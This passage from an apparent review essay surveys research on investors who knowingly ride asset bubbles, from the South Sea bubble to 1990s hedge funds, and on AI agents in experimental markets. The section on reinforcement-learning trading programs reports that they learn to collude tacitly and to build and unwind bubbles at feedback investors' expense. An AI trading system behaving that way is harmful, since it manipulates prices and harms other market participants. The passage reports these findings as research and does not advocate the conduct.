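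The cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player believes that all the others think less far ahead than she does, also predicts bubbles under a cap. Its level-0 players buy with probability one half, and higher levels buy hoping to sell to them. But without a cap, it predicts that everyone above level 0 buys at every price, whereas actual buying fell from 100% to 54% at prices where players might be last. A model with noisy best replies allows for this drop because buying is less profitable at those prices. It fitted the data better overall (p = 0.01), and better still when people could differ in how noisy they were. The cognitive hierarchy model did better only when the first price was always 1 and everyone knew her place in the trading order.

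Neither model predicts buying at the top price well. The value of Λ that best fits all the data is 0.3, which implies that about 43% of players who know they are last will buy. The cognitive hierarchy's best fit puts about 60% of people at level 0 and implies that about 30% will buy. In the experiment, 10% did. Moinas and Pouget explain that the estimates have to include this much noise because people bought less often than the models predict at prices where buying was worthwhile. Risk aversion could account for some of that, though their measure of it didn't significantly predict who bought.

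Another possibility is that people predict the next player's choice from the average buying rate across several prices. Suppose nearly everyone buys at 1 and 10, and 27% buy at 100. A player at 10 who groups the three prices together expects the next player to buy about 76% of the time, and so buys. This is called an analogy-based expectation. A version with two groups, one for prices at which a player can't be last and one for all other prices, fitted about as well as a model of noisy best replies once Moinas and Pouget excluded the game in which every player knew her position.

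In all of these models, people buy because they expect to resell. The models differ in whether they treat that expectation as accurate, and the experiment can't settle this directly because players chose only whether to buy. It would help to ask players how likely the next player was to buy, or to replace the later players with programs that always refuse and tell the remaining players about the change.

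### Language models and longer reasoning

Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and two colleagues tested language models in sequential bubble games in *AI Bubbles with Large Language Models* (*Oxford Working Papers in Mathematical and Computational Finance*, 2026). Ouyang and Sui cite the study as finding that more reasoning effort alone does not eliminate the bubbles.

Game theory gives little reason to expect that longer reasoning would stop a model from buying the worthless asset. If there is no cap on the price, buying can be an equilibrium, so even a model that reasons flawlessly might buy. If there is a cap, longer reasoning leads a model to refuse only if it also expects later traders to reason as far, and a model trained on accounts of human speculation may well not expect that.

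Persistent bubbles therefore don't show whether a model has misunderstood the game or is betting that later traders will buy. Its choice at the highest possible price would be more informative, because a model that buys there is confused. If it refuses at that price but buys at lower ones, researchers could tell it that every later trader is a program that always refuses. If it then stopped buying, that would show it had been counting on later traders to buy.

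## Informed investors who bought into real bubbles

Players in the bubble game knew that the asset was worthless because the experimenters told them, but nobody announces the fundamental value of a real share. To show that an investor knowingly overpaid, a researcher has to establish that the price was too high and that the investor thought so when he bought.

### A bank in the South Sea bubble

The South Sea Company took over British government debt in exchange for its own shares. Its share price rose from about £130 at the start of 1720 to nearly £1,000 that summer, then fell below £200 by the end of the year. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) examines the daily trades of Hoare's Bank, a London goldsmith bank, and concludes that the bank believed the stock was overvalued, bought it anyway and made a large profit.

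Informed investors may fail to trade against a bubble because they can't sell short, or because they manage other people's money and can't risk a bad year. Temin and Voth found that neither problem constrained Hoare's Bank. They argue that the bank could predict other investors' enthusiasm, and that informed investors may trade against a bubble only when some event leads them to act together.

The profit alone is weak evidence of what the bank believed, since a bank that thought the shares were cheap at first and expensive later would also have bought low and sold high. In principle, a bank's lending is a better guide to its beliefs than its trading. A lender who accepts shares as security for a loan can lose from a crash but gains nothing from a further rise. If a bank pays the full market price for shares but will lend only a small part of that price against them, it probably expects to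 sell before they fall.

One bank's success also doesn't show that riding the bubble was a good bet. Hoare's and its ledgers survived, while investors who went bankrupt are less likely to have left such good records. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) retells the story of Isaac Newton, who sold his South Sea shares for £7,000, a profit of £3,500, then bought back in and lost £20,000, which he blamed on "the madness of people".

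The economist Peter Garber argues that the buyers of 1720 were backing a plausible plan, in which the company would use its hold on the government debt to raise a large fund of credit for commerce. The plan failed, but a price can collapse because a reasonable gamble went badly. If Hoare's had thought the gamble reasonable at the price, its purchases would need no special explanation, so the example depends on whether Temin and Voth are right about what the bank believed.

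### Hedge funds and technology stocks

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, studied many more investors during the technology boom of the late 1990s. They collected the quarterly shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to the American regulator from 1998 to 2000. They picked the managers from lists published before 1998 so that the sample wouldn't favour funds that later did well. They defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. These stocks quadrupled in price in about two years, peaked in March 2000 and lost more than half of the gain by the end of that year.

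| End of quarter | Technology stocks as a share of the hedge funds' shareholdings | As a share of the whole stock market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 | 31% | 21% |

The funds therefore held more technology stocks than an investor who bought the whole market. Their holdings were highest relative to the market in September 1999, six months before the peak, and the difference had almost disappeared by the end of 2000.

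These reports leave out short positions, so a fund could have owned technology stocks and bet against them at the same time. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for this by measuring how closely the funds' returns followed technology stocks. For funds run by the five largest managers, they estimated that technology made up 49% of the net investment in stocks (standard error 8 points). Many funds sold short, but mainly to protect against a fall in the whole market.

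The managers' timing is the best evidence in these data that they knew what they were buying. They tended to reduce their holdings of a technology stock before its price collapsed and move into others that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar stocks by about 4.5% a quarter. Simple trend-following can't easily explain this, because the comparison stocks had similar recent price rises. Good research on companies might explain it, since a manager who heard early that a firm's sales were disappointing would sell before the fall, even if she thought the sector as a whole was fairly priced. However, the managers' holdings outside technology did no better than similar stocks, which suggests that they were good at predicting other investors' enthusiasm.

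Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for George Soros, knew that technology stocks were overvalued but expected to get out in time. Asked why he hadn't sold earlier, he said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." His firm had bet on a crash in early 1999, which was too soon. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy technology stocks, and his fund closed before the crash because its returns couldn't keep up. A Wall Street analyst who had dealt with both men said that both were forced out.

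The 53 managers' holdings were too small to have caused the boom. They held about $49 billion of shares in March 2000, with a technology weighting ten percentage points above the market's. That excess came to roughly $5 billion, when the whole Nasdaq was worth more than $5 trillion. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) looked at a much wider group of investors. Between 1997 and March 2000, institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did, and hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers. When prices turned in March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before. Some of the best-informed investors therefore seem to have sold their overpriced shares to people who knew less.

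### Whether technology stocks were overpriced at all

In slides for their paper, Brunnermeier and Nagel ask whether internet stocks were in a price bubble and answer, "We assume so and try to understand it." They had some grounds for the assumption. They cite an estimate that the stocks were priced as if average earnings would grow by about 3,000% in ten years and investors required no return in the meantime.

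Pastor and Veronesi, in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), defended the prices by arguing that uncertainty about a firm's future growth raises the value of its shares. Suppose a share will pay 1 next year, the payment will then grow at a constant rate forever, and investors require a return of 10%. The share is worth 1 divided by the difference between 10% and the growth rate. If growth will certainly be 5%, the share is worth 20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth either 12.5 or 50, an average of 31.25. Expected growth is 5% in both cases, but the uncertainty raises the value by more than half.

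If investors then learn that growth will be 2%, the price falls by 60%, even though nobody made a mistake. Pastor and Veronesi also pointed out that the same uncertainty would make prices swing widely, as Nasdaq prices did. The example exaggerates the effect, because no firm can outgrow the economy forever, and the price increase is smaller if the unusual growth lasts only ten or twenty years. But the argument is still a good reason not to infer a bubble from a crash.

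If Pastor and Veronesi are right, many hedge funds may have paid a fair price for a risky asset and sold it skilfully. Druckenmiller thought the price was too high, so he would still have been acting on his beliefs about other investors, but he would have been wrong about the price.

### Waiting for enough others to sell

Even if technology stocks were overpriced, it isn't obvious why informed investors didn't end the boom when together they could have. Abreu and Brunnermeier modeled this problem. In their model, a share price at first grows quickly for good reasons. At some point those reasons run out, but enthusiastic buyers who believe in a "new economy" keep the price growing as before.

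Informed traders discover the overpricing one after another. Suppose it takes 15 months from the first to the last. A trader who notices today knows only that the overpricing began in the past 15 months, so she could be the first to notice or the last. She is too small to move the price by herself. The price falls to fundamental value only when enough informed traders, say 80%, have sold. She wants to sell just before that happens.

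The lecture notes by Levin (2006), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, give a compact version of her decision. Write g for the growth rate of the price and r for the return on cash. Let β be the fraction of the price that would vanish in a crash, and h the chance per month of a crash, given that there hasn't been one yet. By waiting a moment longer, she earns g − r on her shares and risks losing β at the rate h. She should therefore hold while h × β is less than g − r, and sell when

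h × β = g − r

To use the rule, she has to work out h from what the others are doing. Suppose every trader waits equally long after noticing. The crash then comes when the last of the necessary 80% sells, and that trader noticed 12 months after the first (80% of 15). If our trader is about to sell and the price is still standing, she can infer that the overpricing began no more than 12 months before she noticed it. If every date in those 12 months were equally likely, the chance of a crash in the coming month would be about one in twelve, or 8.3%. The model has a constant chance λ per month that the good reasons run out, which makes earlier dates slightly more likely and gives

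h = λ ÷ (1 − e^(−12λ))

With λ at 1% a month, h is 8.8%. If the price outgrows cash by 5% a month, under the rule she sells when β reaches 0.05 ÷ 0.088, or about 57% of the price. If the fundamental value grows at the same rate as cash after the good reasons run out, the overpricing reaches that level after 16.7 months. The necessary 80% have noticed by month 12, so each trader must wait about 4.7 months after noticing before selling.

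| Months since she noticed | Chance of a crash per month | Expected loss from waiting (% of price per month) | Extra gain from waiting (% of price per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Just after 1.7 | 7.2% | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 4.7 | 8.8% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 9.9% | 5.6 | 5.0 |

A trader runs no risk for the first 1.7 months after noticing the bubble, because even the last trader to notice does so 1.7 months before the crash. After that, her risk rises with each month that passes without a crash.

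In this example, enough traders know about the bubble by month 12 to burst it, and all of them know by month 15. The price keeps rising until month 16.7, when it is 2.3 times the fundamental value. The 80% who noticed first sell before the crash, and the rest lose 57% of the value of their shares.

In the model, traders stop trying to sell ahead of one another well before the point where everyone sells on noticing the bubble, because an earlier crash is smaller and gives them less reason to sell. If everyone sold immediately, the crash would come at month 12, when only 45% of the price would be at risk. A trader's expected loss from waiting would then be 4% a month, less than the 5% she would gain, so she would wait.

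The result depends heavily on how quickly the news spreads. If the informed traders all noticed within 7.5 months, the bubble would burst after 6.9 months, when it made up 29% of the price. If they took 30 months, they would never burst it themselves, and it would grow until an outside event ended it, which the model assumes will eventually happen.

If all the traders knew when the overpricing began, the bubble couldn't start. They would all know the last possible date for the crash, and each would try to sell before the others, which would push the selling back to the start, as in the bubble game with a cap. The 15-month spread prevents this by keeping the overpricing from becoming common knowledge. By month 15 every informed trader knows about it, but as Levin points out, they don't all know that they all know until month 30. Each further order of knowledge takes another 15 months, so the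 crash comes long before the overpricing could become common knowledge.

News can therefore crash the market even if it contains nothing about fundamental value, because it lets traders sell at the same moment. Dates that everyone can foresee have no effect. If traders sell together too soon, the price holds, and they infer that the bubble is younger than they feared. In the model, even traders who had already left then buy back in.

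The model fits some of what happened around 2000, including the hedge funds' early exit. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* treats the institutions' sell-off in March as evidence for the model, but this is only suggestive, since institutions would also have sold together if they had all reacted to the same bad news.

The model also doesn't describe a group in which everyone knows the truth. The informed traders profit at the expense of enthusiastic buyers who are wrong, so the no-trade results don't apply. As in the example of the tenth who err, people who know better leave an error uncorrected because others really do make it. But selling isn't purely a case of strategic complements here, because each trader wants to sell before the others rather than with them. Telling each informed trader privately that the share is overpriced would change nothing once they had all noticed, but a public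 announcement of when the overpricing began would end the bubble at once.

### A share that everyone knows is worthless

Franklin Allen, Stephen Morris and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1993 that a bubble is possible even if every trader is rational. They counted a price as a bubble only if everybody knew it was too high.

Their examples are intricate, but a simple case with invented numbers shows the main idea. Ann, Bob and Carol own shares and trade in a market that doesn't reveal who is selling. All three have privately learned that the shares will never pay anything. Each thinks there is an even chance that one of the others hasn't heard, in which case that person will pay 40 for a share tomorrow. A share is therefore worth 20 to each of them today, and none will sell for less. The price can stay at 20 until tomorrow, when all three try to sell and nobody buys.

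All of them are right about the share, but each overestimates the chance that somebody else is uninformed. This mistake in their second-order beliefs isn't irrational, because the chance is real given what each of them knows.

The bubble also depends on other conditions. A trader who hadn't heard the news would wonder why anyone was selling, so sellers must sometimes have ordinary reasons, such as needing cash. Anonymity matters because a seller whose trades everyone could see might reveal that she had heard the news. Short selling must also be limited. Otherwise a single informed trader who met uninformed buyers would sell without limit at 40 and drive the price down.

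Because the example needs so many conditions, it shows that such a bubble is possible but not that it is common. The bubble is also fragile, since the price would fall to zero if Ann said aloud that the shares were worthless, even though Bob and Carol already know this.

### Disagreement, and buying ahead of the crowd

People can also pay more than they think an asset is worth when nobody is hiding anything. In a 1978 model by Michael Harrison and David Kreps, investors can't sell short. They disagree about an asset's prospects, know that they disagree, and don't change their minds.

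Suppose a share will eventually pay either 100 or nothing. News about the payoff will arrive tomorrow, and everyone agrees that the news is equally likely to be good or bad. One group of investors thinks it will be very informative, and the other thinks it will be less so. Both groups have plenty of cash, so whichever group is more optimistic sets the price.

| | Value to the first group | Value to the second group | Price |
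|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow, after good news | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Tomorrow, after bad news | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Today | 50 if held to the end | 50 if held to the end | 60 |

Suppose two groups of investors agree today that a share is worth 50 to someone who keeps it. Whoever owns it tomorrow can sell it to the other group if that group values it more, so tomorrow's price will average 60, and investors will pay 60 today. Brunnermeier, in lecture slides on theories of bubbles, calls this option to resell crucial for speculation.

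Everyone in the example is right about what the others believe, so announcing those beliefs would not end the bubble. Banning resale would bring the price down to 50. A hedge fund that bought technology stocks in 1999 might likewise have expected to sell to investors who honestly disagreed with it. Its holdings would have looked the same if it had instead been waiting for others to notice a bubble.

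In these models the informed investors take advantage of a high price. Informed investors can also create one, as J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 with a model of positive-feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

Here is a simple version. Good news raises the value of a share from 100 to 110. The feedback traders respond tomorrow, and for every 1 that the price rises today, their buying will push tomorrow's price 0.5 above the value. If today's price goes to 110 and stops, tomorrow's will be 115. Informed traders can see this coming and buy today, which makes today's rise bigger and tomorrow's feedback buying stronger. They have no reason to stop until the two prices are equal:

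p = 110 + 0.5 × (p − 100), which gives p = 120

The informed traders know the share is worth 110, yet they have doubled the rise. Without them, the price would have peaked at 115. The usual argument that informed traders stabilise prices depends on them trading against other people's errors, but here they make more money by trading ahead of those errors.

Brunnermeier and Nagel consider their hedge fund results consistent with both this model and Abreu and Brunnermeier's. The two models imply different amounts of harm by the funds, because informed traders let a bubble run in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model but help to inflate it in this one.

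### AI speculators that plan ahead

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied whether trading programs could learn to profit from feedback traders in this way. Their programs learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, and are not language models like those in the laboratory markets.

The programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) mostly reacted to the current situation. They used a method called Q-learning, which Goldstein (2026) explains in slides for a European Central Bank conference. Each program keeps a table of the estimated payoff from every action in every situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate for its current situation, sometimes experiments, and updates the table after each result.

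Several informed programs trading in the same market learned to trade less aggressively against one another, without communicating or being told to collude, and earned higher profits than competition would allow. When there was little random trading, they used price triggers, holding back as long as prices looked normal and trading aggressively after a suspicious move. When there was a lot of random trading, they discarded aggressive strategies too readily to learn their true value. Goldstein calls the first behavior "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both lead to high profits, so profits alone can't show which one occurred.

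*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes the group's work on programs that plan. The market contains positive-feedback investors, a few large informed speculators, and arbitrageurs with too little capital to correct the price alone. The speculators can all buy heavily at once, wait for the rising price to draw in the feedback investors, and then sell to them. They can also do the reverse, pushing the price below fundamental value to create a "negative bubble".

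This is harder than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far from fundamental value, each speculator would do better to sell before the others, so a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does. Dou calls this time inconsistency. Ordinary colluders deter cheating by threatening to punish it, usually by ending the profitable arrangement. But if someone cheats early and no large bubble forms, the others have little to punish the cheat with.

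Planning helps because a speculator has to make a bad trade now to get a better one later. A program has reason to buy an overpriced share only if it can predict how its purchase will change other investors' demand, so Dou and co-authors gave their programs an explicit planning module. In simulations, the programs learned to build bubbles together and then unwind them, using a more elaborate form of price trigger to stay coordinated. They settled on these destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong.

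The mathematical part of the work shows that such coordinated bubbles can be an equilibrium, and in the simulations, programs discovered them without help. Goldstein explains that groups of learning programs are too complicated for standard theory, and that data on real ones are scarce. He also argues that experiments on programs raise fewer doubts than experiments on people about whether the results carry over to real markets. His argument is reasonable for the trading programs, because a firm could deploy the same algorithm it tested. But the researchers invented the rest of the simulated market, including how strongly the feedback investors respond, and real trend-followers who kept losing money might stop following trends.

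It is also unclear whether these programs have anything like a belief about other people's errors, because a program can learn that buying today raises demand tomorrow without representing tomorrow's buyers as mistaken. A person or a language model might change strategy immediately if told that the feedback investors had left the market. The program would have to learn this from new experience, and might keep trying to create bubbles, with no feedback investors left to buy, until its losses changed its estimates.

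Researchers disagree about how people would fare against such programs. Goldstein reports that humans have an advantage in many cases in early theoretical work. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, warns that AI agents could learn how people think and respond while people can't reliably predict the agents. Human traders would then be in much the same position as the feedback investors in these models. Brunnermeier recommends keeping some markets separate so that people can fall back on them, and giving central banks simpler rules.

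## Language models forecasting a price they can calculate

Hedge funds and trading programs reveal what they expect only through what they buy and sell. In a forecasting market, participants only predict the price, and a computer trades for them. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues ran six of these markets, each with six people and 50 periods (*Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, 2008). Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues later gave nearly the same instructions to language models (*Machine Spirits*, 2026).

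Each participant advises a pension fund, which can keep its money in a bank at 5% interest per period or buy a share that pays an average dividend of 3. The fundamental value of the share is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60, because 60 in the bank also earns 3. The instructions state both numbers, so anyone can calculate the value. They also explain that a fund buys more shares when its adviser forecasts a higher price. They don't reveal the equation that sets the price:

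price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points. The loss grows with the square of the error, and an error of 7 or more earns nothing.

Suppose five advisers keep forecasting 80 and the sixth, who has calculated the share's value, keeps forecasting 60. The average forecast is 76.7 and the price is about 75.9. The five miss by 4.1 and earn about 848 points each, while the sixth misses by 15.9 and earns nothing. Her best forecast would have been 78.9. If she had joined the others at 80, the price would have been 79.05 and all six would have earned 1,276 points, less than 2% below the maximum, despite overestimating the share's value by a third.

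Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) point out in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* that experiments like this are repeated versions of Nagel's guessing game. Here the solution is 60 instead of 0, and the fraction is 20/21 instead of two-thirds, which makes the solution much harder to reach by reasoning about others. In the two-thirds game, twelve rounds of elimination lower the highest remaining guess from 100 to below 1. In the forecasting market, forecasts can be as high as 1,000, and lowering that limit to within 1 of the solution takes 141 rounds.

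The participants may not even have known about the ceiling when they started. Saxena and colleagues report that people learned of it only if they tried to exceed it. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* describes them as knowing it in advance, but the original instructions don't mention a ceiling.

### What people forecast

Large bubbles formed in five of the six groups. Across all six, the average peak price was about 790, thirteen times the share's value. In the groups with bubbles, the price took about 16 periods to reach its first peak and about 3 more to fall below half that peak.

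The price can exceed the value of 60 without any forecasting errors. If everyone forecasts 81 for the next period, today's price is 80. If everyone then forecasts 82.05, the next price is 81. The gap between price and value grows by 5% a period and every forecast is right. Economists call this a rational bubble. But in four of the six groups the gap grew significantly faster than 5% a period, and in the three groups that *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* analysed closely, the growth rate itself increased over time.

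The price equation implies that when the gap grows faster than 5%, the average forecast is too low. For example, a price of 160 today means that the average forecast for tomorrow is 165. If tomorrow's price is 190, that forecast was 25 too low, and most of the group probably earned nothing. Anyone who learns from the error will forecast a higher price next time, which pushes the price up further. People in such a market could keep raising their forecasts without thinking about why the others were raising theirs.

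It's also unclear how many of them had calculated the value of 60, because they only had to state a price. Hommes and colleagues attribute the bubbles to trend-chasing and found that members of a group tended to settle on a common forecasting strategy.

### Reversing the feedback

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two versions of a forecasting market that differ in how the price responds to forecasts. Apart from a small random term, the equations were

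positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

The market with positive feedback resembles a market for shares, where people who expect high prices buy more. The market with negative feedback resembles a market for crops, where farmers who expect high prices grow more, and the extra supply lowers the price. The equilibrium price is 60 in both, but if the average forecast is 80, the price is 79 with positive feedback and 41 with negative feedback. The same error therefore costs a group almost nothing with positive feedback but wipes out everyone's earnings with negative feedback. Forecasts are strategic complements with positive feedback and strategic substitutes with negative feedback, like the prices in Fehr and Tyran's later experiment.

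An early draft, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), describes 78 participants in thirteen markets. Prices typically settled at 60 within ten periods with negative feedback, but with positive feedback they swung widely and often stayed away from 60 for a long time. Participants in the positive feedback markets seemed to add about two-thirds of the latest price change to their forecasts on average, while those in the negative feedback markets seemed to ignore it.

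Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated this experiment in early 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using six copies of one model in each market and telling them which kind of feedback they faced. With negative feedback, GPT-4 reached equilibrium in 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 in about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings, while GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. Like the human participants, both models followed trends only with positive feedback. When GPT-4 could see only one of its own previous answers, it didn't converge in either kind of market.

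The agents also had to explain each forecast. In one GPT-3.5 market, the price stopped rising when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though the agent wrote that the upward trend would continue. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower forecast to randomness in the model's output. The bubble therefore burst without any agent explaining why it should, which is a reason to be careful with models' explanations of their forecasts.

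### Fifteen models, each playing against copies of itself

Saxena and colleagues reran the 2008 market with 15 language models, using 6 to 20 markets for each. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the share's value, for at least three periods in a row. The table gives results for people and nine of the models.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak |
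|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 425 | 954 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 | 913 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| o3 | 100% | 145 | 810 |
| People | 83% | 204 | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 428 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 76 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 |

OLMO-Think, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, pushed the price almost to 955, the highest that the limit on forecasts allows. Every copy of Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60, the fundamental value, in every period, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 Mini were at or very near it. The remaining seven models avoided bubbles but didn't settle as closely on 60, and at least 79% of their agents made systematically biased forecasts. Henning and colleagues had found that language models mostly keep prices near fundamental value when they trade, but five of these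 fifteen models clearly didn't when they forecast.

Most of the bubbles grew faster than a rational bubble could. The bubbles in o3's markets almost certainly weren't rational either, although their growth was significantly above 5% in only one of six markets. That test has few periods to use when a bubble is short. The o3 bubbles took about eight periods to reach peaks averaging 810, while a bubble growing at 5% would raise a price of 100 to only about 119 in that time.

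Saxena and colleagues think bubbles come from models of middling ability that extrapolate aggressively. Weak models don't fit a steep curve to rising prices, and strong ones calculate the price of 60 and keep forecasting it. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing how 15 models behaved, so it needs testing on other models.

Saxena and colleagues have better evidence on the effect of reasoning from Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on and off. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the agents to look for curves and accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52% of another 40 markets.

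Reasoning made this model's markets much worse, apparently because it used the extra thinking to extrapolate more elaborately. Across the models, explanations from markets with bubbles contained a lot of curve-fitting and few references to a fundamental value. Qwen3-14B had everything it needed to calculate 60 but probably didn't treat the calculation as relevant, so it is a poor example of an agent that knows the truth and departs from it because of others.

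### Six different models in one market

In markets made up of copies of a single model, every model except Qwen3-32B either always formed bubbles or never did. Saxena and colleagues then ran 50 markets with the same six models in each. Two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, had always formed bubbles in the single-model markets, while R1-Llama, Gemma, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash never had.

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 markets. In 15 of the others, the price stayed calm, mostly close to 60, and in the remaining 9 it moved around more. The markets were identical except for randomness in the models' answers. In six markets, the bubble came late, after a fairly calm first half of 25 periods.

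The two models that form bubbles among their own copies could not have pushed the price up this far alone. If the other four had always forecast 60, the two would have had to forecast 816 to hold the price at 300, and even forecasts of 1,000 would have raised it only to 358. Saxena and colleagues similarly note that if GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had stayed at 60, the price could not have passed about 660, but in some markets it went well above that. So at least one of the models that forecast 60 among their own copies must have helped inflate these bubbles.

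Lowering the randomness of the models' output didn't make the markets predictable. At the lowest setting, bubbles formed in 11 of 20 markets, though none came late. Those markets all used the same combination of models, however, and when Saxena and colleagues used five copies of Qwen3-14B and one other model, every market had a bubble.

### One capable model among five trend-followers

Saxena and colleagues examined Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, each as the sixth forecaster in markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both first forecast the fundamental value of 60, but abandoned it as the price climbed.

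| Market | Sixth agent's average earnings per period | Each Qwen agent's | Periods from bottom to peak | Periods from peak to half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-14B and Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Five Qwen3-14B and GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Six Qwen3-14B | none | not reported | 6.6 | 8.6 |

In its explanations, GPT-5 Mini moved gradually from the fundamental value to a blend of value and trend, and then to extrapolation alone. It earned less than the Qwen agents around it, perhaps because it kept giving weight to the fundamental value long after the price had moved away from it. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to describe how the other participants seemed to be forecasting, predict their next forecasts and choose its own accordingly. It earned 67% more than GPT-5 Mini, and also more than the Qwen agents around it.

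Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash exploited the others and made the market more volatile, while GPT-5 Mini calmed it. "Exploited" is too strong, because each agent's earnings depend only on its own accuracy, so Gemini-3-Flash did not take its earnings from anyone. The Qwen agents earned 18 fewer points per period beside Gemini-3-Flash than beside GPT-5 Mini, but Saxena and colleagues report no evidence that the difference is larger than chance would produce.

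The effects on volatility are clearer for GPT-5 Mini, which lengthened the rise from 6.6 periods to 9.2. Gemini-3-Flash barely changed the speed of the rise. Its bubbles mainly collapsed faster, which makes price movements bigger but also ends the overpricing sooner. Human bubbles collapsed faster still.

Neither model was wrong to leave 60, because an agent that stays there while the other five are at 300 earns nothing, and the price is still about 250. But both models earned far less than the 1,300 points that a perfect forecast earns, so neither predicted the Qwen agents accurately.

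### Did the models reason about each other's errors?

Gemini-3-Flash is the closest example in these markets of an agent that can calculate the right price but forecasts a different one because of others' mistakes. It always forecast 60 when all the other participants were copies of itself, so it could do the calculation. With the same instructions but different participants, it forecast something else. Its explanations refer to the others' forecasts, and its earnings suggest that its approach, whatever it was, worked better than GPT-5 Mini's.

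But an agent can also leave 60 by following the trend, as Ouyang and Sui's trading agents may have done and as GPT-5 Mini's explanations eventually describe. Language models follow trends even when they have nobody to outguess. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, found that models forecasting individual stock returns expect trends to continue, although such returns tend to reverse. Models also do badly when the trend is hard to read. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) gave agents zigzagging price histories in a setting with network effects, where each agent gains more from taking part if others do. The agents' expectations scattered, and stronger network effects moved those expectations further from equilibrium.

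An agent may also change its mind about the share's value. The instructions call the dividends uncertain and attribute the average of 3 to the pension fund's experts. An agent that forecasts 60 and then sees a price of 200 could decide that the other advisers are chasing a trend, or that it has misunderstood how the market values the share. In the second case it is learning from the crowd. This second reading is more likely because the agent doesn't know the price equation, so it can't work out how much of the price comes from the other advisers' forecasts.

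Gemini-3-Flash's explanations sometimes mention the price equation, which was not in its instructions, so it had probably learned it in training. An agent that knows the equation can calculate the others' average forecast from the price. A price of 300, for example, implies that the average forecast was 312. Gemini-3-Flash's apparent insight into the other agents may therefore come partly from applying a remembered formula.

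Saxena and colleagues tested for such memories by showing each model the instructions and asking which experiment they came from. Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 identified the 2008 paper, and these four and Gemini-2.5-Flash described its main result. Qwen3-14B did neither. None of the models reported that the bubbles had reached nearly 1,000, and most guesses were between 100 and 300.

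Saxena and colleagues argue that memory doesn't drive the main results, and they are probably mostly right. A model reenacting the experiment would have started a bubble, but Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini opened at 60. Recognising the paper can't by itself explain Gemini-3-Flash's success, since GPT-5 Mini also recognised it and earned much less. The o3 results are harder to judge, because the model had the result in memory and produced bubbles every time. Its 1,800 explanations use the word "laboratory" 311 times, though Saxena and colleagues say it was trying to maximise earnings, not imitate people.

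A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its forecast. The GPT-3.5 agent, for example, predicted a rise while lowering its number. Researchers could learn more from the forecasts by also asking Gemini-3-Flash for the share's value. If it kept giving a value of 60 while forecasting a price of 500, its belief about the value would clearly not have changed. They could also show it the same rising numbers twice, described once as prices in a market of forecasters and once as readings from an instrument. A model that was only extending the trend would give the same forecast both times.

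A third test would tell the model before the first period that the other five agents follow trends. If its forecast moved away from 60 before it saw any prices, the move would have to come from its beliefs about those agents. In the markets that Saxena and colleagues ran, both capable models moved away from 60 only after the price had risen. They reacted to errors that had already happened, whereas Keynes's investor anticipates errors when she turns down a share she thinks is cheap because she expects the market to value it even lower in three months.

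### Newer models

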